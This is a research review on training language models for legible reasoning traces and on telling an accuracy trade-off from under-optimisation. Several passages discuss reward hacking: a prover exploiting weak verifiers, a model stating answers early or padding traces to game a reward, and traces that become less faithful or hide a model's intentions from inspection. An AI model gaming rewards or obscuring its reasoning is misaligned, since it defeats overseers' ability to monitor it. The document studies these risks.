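In Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, the reward acts on the working trace and comes close to the transfer utility that Roytburg and colleagues measured. The source model writes a full response, and the researchers cut it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. A weaker model, whose parameters do not change, continues from there. In the main experiment, the reward was

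0.1 × (source model is right) + 1.0 × (weaker model is right) + a format reward

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. This favours the thorough trace of the remainder problem over the terse one.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the weaker model. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3B Llama.

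| Source model and benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward | With transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen, AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, GPQA | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

The transfer reward did not lower Qwen's score on any of the five benchmarks, though some of the gains are too small to mean much. In another comparison in the same paper, the outcome reward alone reached 76.8% on MATH-500, which would shrink the gain on that benchmark to 0.2 points. The transfer reward also sped up training. Qwen reached 76.2% after 40 steps with it and after 100 steps without it, and the weaker model added only about 7% to the computation in each step.

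The Llama result is an exception, with a loss of 5 points. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the most common answer in 64 attempts was right more often with the transfer reward (63.4%) than without it (59.8%). That helps someone who can run 64 attempts, but a user who asks once is more likely to get a wrong answer.

Whether a legibility reward lowers accuracy may depend on which weaker model the developer chooses as the reader. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen with the 3B Llama as the reader, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, also below the figure for the outcome reward. With a 1.5B Qwen model as the reader, it was 77.6%. So compared with the outcome reward, both runs with the Llama reader lost accuracy and both with Qwen readers gained it. Perhaps the Llama model often failed even when the trace was good, which would make the reward noisy.

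In the same experiment, late in training with the outcome reward alone, the source model's accuracy stayed level, but the weaker model became clearly worse at finishing the source model's traces. With the transfer reward, the weaker model kept getting better at finishing them.

However, Lee and colleagues measured this success with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model that had supplied the reward. They do not report a test with another reader, so the traces may be easier for that model to follow but no easier for a Llama model or a person.

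The source model could also earn the reward in unhelpful ways. It could state the answer as soon as it had a good guess, and the weaker model could copy it. It could also pad the end with needless checks, which would put more of the useful working before the cut, because the cut depends on the length of the response. Lee and colleagues found an advantage even when the weaker model saw only the first 10% to 30% of the trace. The source model may have learned to set out its approach early, or only to give the answer early. Recording where the answer first appears, and repeating the comparison with everything after that point removed, would help distinguish these explanations.

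### Rewarding explanations that teach

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, designed a reward that guards against giving the answer away. Their teacher model receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. The reward is

r = S − λK

where S measures how likely a student model finds the solution after reading the explanation, K measures how surprising the explanation itself is to the student, and λ sets the balance between them.

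S is based on the student's log-probabilities for the tokens of the solution. K uses the same KL divergence as the penalty described earlier to compare two sets of probabilities at each token of the explanation, the teacher's given the problem and the solution, and the student's given only the problem. Both S and K combine an average over tokens with the value for the worst token, so one large leap still affects the score when a long explanation has many easy steps.

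Suppose the teacher opens its explanation of the remainder problem with "The answer is 1". S is high, because the student now expects the right solution. But before reading the "1", the student has seen only the problem and might give each of the five possible remainders a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives 1 a probability of 0.99. The KL divergence at that token is about 1.5. If the teacher first works out the cycle and notes that 100 is a multiple of 4, the student also expects a 1, and the divergence is close to zero.

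Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen teacher in this way, with another 7B Qwen model as the student. They then compared distillation from the teacher's explanations with distillation from DeepSeek-R1 traces that another model had cleaned up, using the same problems and solutions for both. The figures are average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student and training examples | Cleaned-up R1 traces | Teacher's explanations |
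|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B, 17,000 | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B, 1,000 | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B, 17,000 | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The explanations did better in every comparison, but one more correct answer on AIME 2024 raises the average by 1.1 points. Four AIME problems account for most of the 5.8-point gap in the third row.

The gain extends to the 32B student, which had no part in the reward but comes from the same family as the 7B student. The teacher also wrote useful explanations for a type of number puzzle that it had not trained on. In another test, the researchers took 16 explanations of each problem from the teacher before its reinforcement learning, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. The ranks correlated with the students' scores at more than 0.89, so the reward seems to measure how much a student of this kind can learn from a text.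 Nobody tested whether people also learn more from the explanations.

These results don't show whether rewarding legibility makes a model worse at solving problems, because the teacher never has to solve one. It has to be given a solution, so the method only works for problems that already have one.

One of the comparisons also helps show whether clearer text makes better training material. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B model with an outcome reward and used its traces to prepare a fresh copy for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the copy prepared with the raw traces scored 38.6%, slightly below the 40.8% for a copy without this preparation. When GPT-4.1-mini first improved the format and structure of the traces, the score was 43.9%. This is close to the test that Bhambri and colleagues' study lacked, and it favours the tidier text. However, GPT-4.1-mini may also have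 corrected mistakes or added steps, so the gain may not be due to clarity alone.

### Whether the reward improves the reasoning or only its appearance

All these rewards face the same objection. A model trained to satisfy a reader may learn to write what the reader accepts, whether or not it is true. Its steps could be convincing but wrong, or correct but largely unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

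The first danger appeared when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for its verifier score, with no check on the answer. With small verifiers, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to exploit their weaknesses. DeepSeek had a similar problem with a reward model for helpfulness: the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. The helpfulness model also scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. But DeepSeek's safety reward model evaluated the trace too, so R1's traces were under some direct pressure beyond the language reward.

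One response is to check the answer as well and train against an adversary, as Kirchner and colleagues did. This makes it harder to earn a reward for a convincing wrong answer, but it protects less against a correct answer with wrong steps, because the label depends only on the answer. The size of the penalty also matters. Kim and Lee intended to lower the reward for convincing translations when the solver was wrong. But a translation with a below-average verifier score always lost 2 points, while one with an above-average score lost only its standardised score, which cannot exceed about 1.7 with four attempts per problem. The translator therefore still lost less on a wrong answer when it was more convincing than average.

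A second reply is to reward a text for what it helps a reader do, not for what the reader thinks of it. The transfer reward is harder to satisfy with style alone, because well-written nonsense would not help a weaker model finish a problem. The teaching reward is more vulnerable because it assumes that the supplied solution is right. If the solution were wrong, the teacher would earn its reward by making the mistake seem natural.

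Neither reply addresses the second danger, that a trace could become clearer but less faithful. A transfer reward encourages a model that can work out the remainder of 7^100 internally to write out the whole cycle anyway. Every step in the longer trace is true, but it is a worse guide than "Fermat, so 1" to how the model got its answer. Kirchner and colleagues raise a more serious version of this worry, that pressure on the trace could teach a model to hide its intentions.

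The main argument for training a separate explanation is that the working trace stays free of the legibility reward, so developers can still inspect it for signs of what the model is doing. The drawback, for readers who cannot check the explanation's steps, is that these rewards don't require the explanation to reflect the working trace. Kim and Lee's prompt told the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but their reward checked only that the translator kept the solver's answer.

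A separate explanation may also fail to protect the trace if the same model writes both, since training on the explanation also changes the parameters that produce the trace. Kim and Lee avoided this by keeping the solver fixed. Developers using a single model would have to check for the problem, which they could do by deleting or altering parts of the trace before and after legibility training and seeing whether the answer depends on them less afterward. None of these experiments included such a test.

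## How to tell a real trade-off from under-optimisation

When a legibility reward lowers accuracy, legibility and accuracy may conflict, or the researchers may have chosen a poor reward, weighted it badly or trained for too short a time. Roytburg and colleagues, who trained no models, raised a similar question when they asked whether the lower transfer utility of more accurate models is inevitable or "a consequence of under-optimization". Experiments can distinguish the two explanations because each predicts different results.

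### The frontier

Fix a reader, a set of problems, and a budget for training and for the tokens written per answer. Write A(m) for the accuracy of a model m and L(m) for its legibility, such as how often the reader can finish its traces. The frontier is the curve

F(a) = the highest L(m) among models within the budget with A(m) ≥ a

F can never rise as a increases, because a stricter accuracy requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. But F can stay flat, and where it does, accuracy can increase without reducing legibility.

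If L(m) is below F(A(m)), the model is under-optimised, because the same budget could have produced a model that is at least as accurate and more legible. If the model is on a downward slope of the frontier, the trade-off is real. Accuracy and legibility could therefore conflict in principle even if today's models are still far from the point where they do.

One example is enough to prove under-optimisation, but a trade-off is harder to establish because it is a claim about every model the budget could produce, including those nobody has trained. Any measured curve is only a lower bound on F, and a better method may raise that bound. *DVAO* (2026) compared several ways of combining a reward for accuracy with one for short answers or correct formatting, varying the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9. Its own method, which adjusts the balance during training, gave better combinations than the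 fixed-weight methods, some of which were unstable. Testing only a fixed-weight method would therefore have led researchers to overestimate the conflict between the two rewards.

### Why comparing existing models does not settle it

Across the 12 models Roytburg and colleagues studied, accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. No developer is known to have trained any of these models to help a weaker reader, although DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. All 12 could therefore lie inside the frontier.

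Suppose three models solve 60%, 70% and 80% of problems, and a weaker model can finish 70%, 60% and 50% of their traces, respectively. The correlation between accuracy and the share of traces the weaker model can finish is −1. But if different training could raise that share to 75% for all three models without reducing their accuracy, the correlation would result from how developers had trained them, not from a real trade-off.

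The models also had different budgets. Kimi-K2 had the highest transfer utility and solved 70% of the problems, so it matched or beat nine of the other models on both measures. That doesn't prove the nine are under-optimised, because Kimi-K2 is much larger than most of them and writes longer traces than all but two.

Comparing models from the same family removes some of these differences. In the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 pairs, the more accurate model ranked one or two places lower for transfer utility. But DeepSeek-R1 ranked seven places above the less accurate model distilled from it. Models in a family may also share a training recipe that does little to optimise legibility, so even a consistent pattern would not prove that the trade-off is real.

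The choice of problems can also create a false trade-off. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers score legibility on tasks the model solves. Suppose one model solves 70 easy problems with a mean legibility of 80, and another solves the same 70 equally clearly, plus ten hard ones with a mean of 40. The second model's overall mean is 75, so it looks less legible even though it was just as clear on the problems both models solved. Roytburg and colleagues avoided this by measuring transfer utility only on problems that every source model had solved. But those problems are relatively easy, which gives a strong model the most opportunity to skip steps.

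### The argument that a trade-off is inevitable

The case for an inevitable trade-off has three premises:

1. Stronger models need fewer written steps.
2. Writing the steps they don't need costs tokens or accuracy.
3. No training can remove that cost.

If all three are true, the most accurate models on a fixed budget must leave out steps that weaker readers need.

The first premise is plausible for easy problems. Boppana and colleagues saved up to 80% of the tokens by stopping traces early on easy recall questions, but much less on hard science questions. People will also give stronger models harder problems, which may take those models as many steps as before. And a model may write steps it doesn't need. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than every model except the two GPT-OSS models, yet they wrote some of the longest traces.

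The second premise is stronger for tokens than for accuracy. Adding steps makes a trace longer unless the model cuts something else, but a clearer trace is not always longer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write traces that other models could follow, and the traces became shorter and more direct as well as more legible.

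Extra steps could raise or lower accuracy. If each added line has a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never catches, 20 added lines will lower accuracy by about two percentage points. But an added line may also expose a mistake. Longer traces can also exceed a length limit. If the limit is 8,192 tokens and a 7,000-token trace grows by a fifth, the model will be cut off before it answers.

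The third premise is the weakest. Requiring legibility can never raise the highest accuracy that a budget allows, but it lowers that maximum only if every model that reaches it writes illegible traces. An outcome reward gives the same score to the terse, thorough and garbled traces of the remainder problem, so some of the most accurate models may well write legibly. Lee and colleagues' transfer reward even raised Qwen's accuracy, which was possible because training with the outcome reward alone had not reached the maximum.

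A separate explanation, like the one Kim and Lee's translator writes, gets around the premise for some readers if the token budget has room for it. It does not help readers who need the working trace itself.

The argument is therefore good reason to think that legibility takes more tokens on problems the source model solves easily, but it doesn't show that legibility must reduce accuracy.

### Sweeping the weight of a legibility reward

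The most direct experiment is to train copies of one model with different weights, λ, on legibility. Each copy earns 1 for a correct answer and λ for a trace that a weaker model can finish. Everything else, including total computation, stays the same. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, running the weaker model added about 7% to each training step, so a fair comparison would give the run without it about 7% more steps.

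Any noisy extra reward can slow training, whatever it rewards. A second control should therefore give some copies of the model legibility scores from other traces chosen at random. If their accuracy falls as much as that of copies given the correct scores, the drop has nothing to do with legibility.

If the outcome-trained model is already on a sloping frontier, any gain in legibility should lower accuracy, no matter how small the weight on legibility is or how long training runs. If the model is under-optimised, legibility should rise at first with no loss of accuracy. All the figures in this example are invented. Legibility here is the percentage of half-finished traces that a weaker model, never used in training, completes correctly, counting only problems that every run solved.

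| Weight λ | Accuracy after 200 steps | Accuracy after 1,000 steps | Legibility after 1,000 steps | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 50% | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 76.9% | 80.1% | 58% | 3,100 |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 79.9% | 66% | 3,500 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 78.4% | 71% | 4,600 |
| 3 | 61.0% | 70.2% | 72% | 6,800 |

A researcher who stopped training at 200 steps would see accuracy fall with every increase in λ and might report a trade-off. After 1,000 steps, λ = 0.3 has raised legibility by 16 points and changed accuracy by only 0.1. If the experiment is large enough to rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy, the outcome-trained model was under-optimised for legibility by at least about 16 points.

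As the weight rises from 0.3 to 1, the model loses 1.5 points of accuracy and gains five points of legibility, which is the first sign of a possible trade-off. From 1 to 3, it loses another 8.2 points of accuracy and gains only one point of legibility. This larger drop probably has more to do with the weight than with legibility.

A badly set reward can make brevity look incompatible with accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reduced reward for correct answers that were too long. When that reward was zero, such answers earned no more than wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. It scored 43.6% on MATH-500, far below its score before training. When long correct answers earned half the normal reward, it scored 82.2%.

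### Costs that resemble a trade-off

In the invented sweep, accuracy could be lower at a weight of 1 because the more legible traces are longer and hit the length limit. The researchers could check this by running the same trained models with a higher limit. Suppose that doubling the limit raises accuracy from 78.4% to 79.8% at a weight of 1, and from 80.0% to 80.1% at a weight of 0. The gap shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.3, so most of the loss came from traces that were cut off. The more legible traces still cost more to generate because they use more tokens, but with the higher limit they reach the correct answer almost as often.

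The loss could also disappear with more training, as it does at the lower weights in the table. Both runs need to continue until their accuracy levels off, because extending only the legible run would favour it. In Lee and colleagues' results, the model with the transfer reward led the outcome-trained one by 1.7 points on MATH-500 after 40 steps, but 60 more steps of outcome training closed the gap. An early comparison can therefore exaggerate the benefit of legibility, and it could exaggerate the cost too.

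A third possibility is that different traces suit different readers. An expert may prefer "Fermat, so 1", while a weaker model can follow the trace only if it includes the whole cycle of remainders. Training on the average of their scores might then make little progress, even without a trade-off against accuracy, because improving the trace for one reader makes it worse for the other.

Roytburg and colleagues may have found a conflict of this kind. They count brevity and low redundancy as aspects of legibility, along with transfer utility. Kimi-K2 ranked first for transfer utility, tenth for brevity and 11th for low redundancy. These results suggest a conflict between a reader in a hurry and a reader who needs detail. To test for this, researchers should let the model write a short version for the first reader and a full version for the second, and report a separate score for each. If each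 version suits its reader and accuracy stays the same, the two readers need different things, but legibility does not conflict with accuracy.

### How large the experiments must be

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose an outcome-trained model solves 80% of problems and a more legible one solves 79%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each model gets its own random sample, the number of problems in each arm of the experiment is

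n = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.01²

or about 25,000. The factor of 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

Giving both models the same problems makes the comparison much more efficient. Problems that both solve, or both fail, reveal nothing about which is better. If d is the share of problems that exactly one model solves, the number needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / 0.01²

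That is about 7,850 problems if d is 10%, and about 3,140 if d is 4%. By the same formula, a paired test on the 500 problems of MATH-500 could reliably detect only a loss of about four points or more if d were 10% and each model answered once. Taking many answers per problem, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces the noise but doesn't make the 500 problems more representative.

Kim and Lee's experiment shows how useful pairing can be. Their translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the 1,024 test problems, changing only about two answers. This is good evidence that it lowered accuracy by well under one percentage point, even though the test set would be much too small for an unpaired comparison.

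Testing on more problems cannot make up for too few training runs, because two runs with the same settings can produce models of different accuracy. If the standard deviation of that accuracy is half a point, detecting a one-point loss takes about six runs per arm; if it is one point, about 17. Lee and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times with different random seeds, but repeated evaluations of one trained model do not show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

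To show that legibility does not reduce performance, a study needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that would matter in practice. Failing to find a statistically significant loss is not evidence that there is none.

### Cheaper tests on finished models

Before training anything, researchers could get some evidence by having a model answer each question 64 times, picking the most legible trace without looking at the answer, and comparing its accuracy with that of a randomly picked trace. The legible picks should be less accurate if there is a real trade-off, and about equally accurate if the problem is under-optimisation.

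Jose's comparison of 100 attempts per question was a partial version of this test. In a full version, the reader that picks the traces should be too weak to recognise the right answer, or it may pick traces because they are correct. A different reader should then rescore the picks, because the highest of 64 scores is partly luck. The researchers should also compare traces of similar length, since attempts that get stuck tend to be both long and wrong.

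If the legible picks are just as accurate, the model can already write such traces, and training would only have to make them more common. Choosing among 64 traces uses 64 times as many tokens as a single attempt, so to show the same result within the original budget, the researchers would have to train a copy on the picks and test it on single attempts. Failing to find such traces would be weaker evidence of a real trade-off, because they could just be rare. If only one trace in 10,000 is legible, 64 attempts will include one less than 1% of the time.

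Another test is to rewrite the first half of a trace in plain language and have the model that produced the trace continue from the rewrite. The rewriter must keep every step and result, including mistakes, add nothing, and not see the right answer. Accuracy may still fall because the model is unfamiliar with the new style, so the test also needs a control version that is equally unfamiliar in style but no clearer than the original.

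If accuracy falls only for the plain version, the rewriter may have lost information that was in the original wording. The next step would be to train the model briefly on plain traces and repeat the test. The loss should disappear if the cause is under-optimisation, but some of it should remain, even with different rewriters, if the trade-off is real.

### Watching for drift and separating the two jobs

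Researchers could test whether a model that starts out writing clearly continues to do so under an outcome reward. They would train one copy of the model on clean traces and another on the same number of tokens from its raw traces, then train both with the same outcome reward, measuring accuracy and legibility at regular intervals. If the copy trained on clean traces stays legible and becomes as accurate as the other, the illegibility was avoidable. If it improves only as its traces become less legible, a trade-off is more likely.

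Timing alone would not prove that drift improves accuracy. In a further pair of runs, researchers could hold one model close to its clean starting style and let the other drift. If the constrained model falls behind, they would need to try a gentler constraint, because a strict one can also prevent useful changes.

Late in training, Lee and colleagues' outcome-trained model produced traces that a weaker model was less able to finish, although the outcome-trained model's own accuracy stayed level. An earlier version was therefore about as accurate, more legible to the weaker model and needed less training, so the later version was by definition inside the frontier. This is the most direct sign of under-optimisation in these studies, although it concerns one small model and one reader.

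It would also help to know whether a loss comes from explaining the reasoning or from making one text serve two purposes. Researchers could compare three arms with the same total number of tokens:

- a single legible trace
- a free working trace followed by an explanation
- a free working trace that uses all the tokens for solving

If the first arm is less accurate than the second, the conflict is between solving and explaining in the same text. If both arms are less accurate than the third, explaining takes tokens that the model could have used to solve the problem. Kim and Lee tested a translator that is close to the second arm, but they did not match total tokens.

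### Readers kept out of training

A source model could learn a convention that works only with the weaker model that supplies its reward. Its score would then rise even if its traces became no clearer to other models or to people. The final test therefore needs to include both people and weaker models from other families.

The human judges should receive equal numbers of right and wrong traces from models in every arm, without knowing which arm each trace came from. They should judge whether each trace is correct and say how easy it was to follow. Running the test with and without a time limit would show whether any benefit comes from clearer reasoning or from having less to read.

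Roytburg and colleagues found that different weak models ranked the 12 source models in similar orders. This supports using one weak model to compare existing traces, but the agreement may not hold once a model has trained against one particular reader.

### Letting a weaker model sample the continuations

Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewards that balance correctness with legibility. They also propose scoring individual steps during reinforcement learning by having a weaker model, instead of the source model, continue from each point in the trace.

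One possible reward uses V(s), the weaker model's chance of reaching the right answer from a partial trace s. It rewards each new step a for the improvement it makes, V(s + a) − V(s). When training adds up these rewards over all the steps, the intermediate values cancel and only the values at the start and the end remain.

Suppose the weaker model solves a problem 20% of the time without help. With a thorough trace, its success rate rises to 50% after one-third of the trace, 80% after two-thirds and 100% at the end. With a terse trace, it stays at 20% until the final line states the answer, then jumps to 100%. Both traces improve success by 80 points in total, so the reward doesn't favour the thorough one overall. Averaging V over the two points before the end gives 65% for the thorough trace and 20% for the terse one. Lee and colleagues' reward does much the same with less compute, by taking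 one continuation from a randomly chosen point.

An average can still reward a model for stating the answer early. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues suggest second-order transfer utility. They find the point in each trace at which the weaker model first gets the right answer, then measure how evenly these points are spread across traces. If every trace gives the answer in its first line, the score is zero. However, a model could get a high score by stating the answer at a random point in each trace. A more direct check is to measure transfer utility using only the text before the answer first appears. When Roytburg and colleagues did this for their existing traces, the ranking of models changed fairly little (average correlation 0.84).

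### What studies in 2026 have tested

Lee and colleagues' experiment is close to this proposal and includes a small sweep. These are the scores of their Qwen model on MATH-500:

| Weight on the model's own answer | Weight on the weaker model's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 75.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 77.0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 77.0% |

Accuracy does not decline steadily as the weight on the transfer reward increases. The one-point dip in the second row is probably noise, since Lee and colleagues' scores for the outcome reward alone differ by 0.6 points. Their comparison does not include a legibility score for each weight, so it does not show the frontier between accuracy and legibility. Their Llama model also lost five points with the transfer reward. Testing a range of weights on that model, with longer training and other readers, would show whether the loss was real and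 lasting.

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus using three other models as readers. They cut each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had every reader continue from each point. The source model earned a reward each time a reader reached the source model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The readers were about as capable as the source models, so the experiment did not test weaker readers.

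The researchers also tried two ways of adding correctness as a training goal. One combined agreement and correctness in a single reward. The other trained for agreement first, then trained the model on correct final answers without directly training the trace. The table gives Qwen3-14B's mean scores over four reasoning benchmarks. The last column measures faithfulness, meaning how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer.

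| Training | Accuracy | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Single combined reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement, then correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

The combined reward did worse than the two-stage method on both accuracy and faithfulness, so its low accuracy was not necessary to reach its faithfulness score. A researcher who had tried only the combined reward could have mistaken a poor method for a trade-off. The drop in accuracy from rewarding agreement alone is also weak evidence of a trade-off, because that reward never favoured right answers over wrong ones.

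The two-stage method still scored one point below training for correctness only, and for Phi-4 the gap was about 1.6 points. Three of the benchmarks have only 120 to 250 questions, so gaps of this size could be chance. On the fourth, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the gaps were 2.6 and 1.7 points, which are harder to dismiss as chance. Because the second stage trains only the final answer, a model could also learn to give the right answer after a trace that points to a wrong one. Testing whether readers of the trace still reach the same answer after the second stage would show whether this happened.

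*Allspark* (2026) uses a related reward to train a weak model as a teacher. The teacher and a student model take turns extending the same trace, and the teacher learns to write passages that lead the student to the right answer. During training, the student is a frozen copy of the model the teacher started from, so no stronger model is involved. The design therefore cannot show whether a strong model loses accuracy when it writes for a weaker reader.

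### What each outcome would mean

No single experiment covers every explanation for a loss, so the verdict depends on the pattern across them.

| Outcome | Verdict | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility rises for new readers and accuracy stays the same | The original model was under-optimised | The experiment can exclude a loss that would matter |
| Accuracy falls with every gain in legibility, using several methods, long training and many runs | A trade-off is likely for this budget and these readers | A meaningless extra reward does not cause the same loss |
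| Accuracy falls under a length limit but recovers when the limit rises | Legibility costs tokens | Both models get the higher limit |
| Accuracy falls early in training but later recovers | Legibility slows training | Both runs continue until accuracy levels off |
| One reader benefits, another does worse and accuracy stays the same | The readers' needs conflict | Separate versions serve both readers |
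| A single text loses accuracy, but a separate explanation does not | Solving and explaining conflict when they share a text | The explanation helps new readers find mistakes |
| Only the reader used in training benefits | The source model has adapted to that reader | The new readers are capable of the task |
| A small experiment finds no significant difference | Undecided | A larger paired test, with more training runs |
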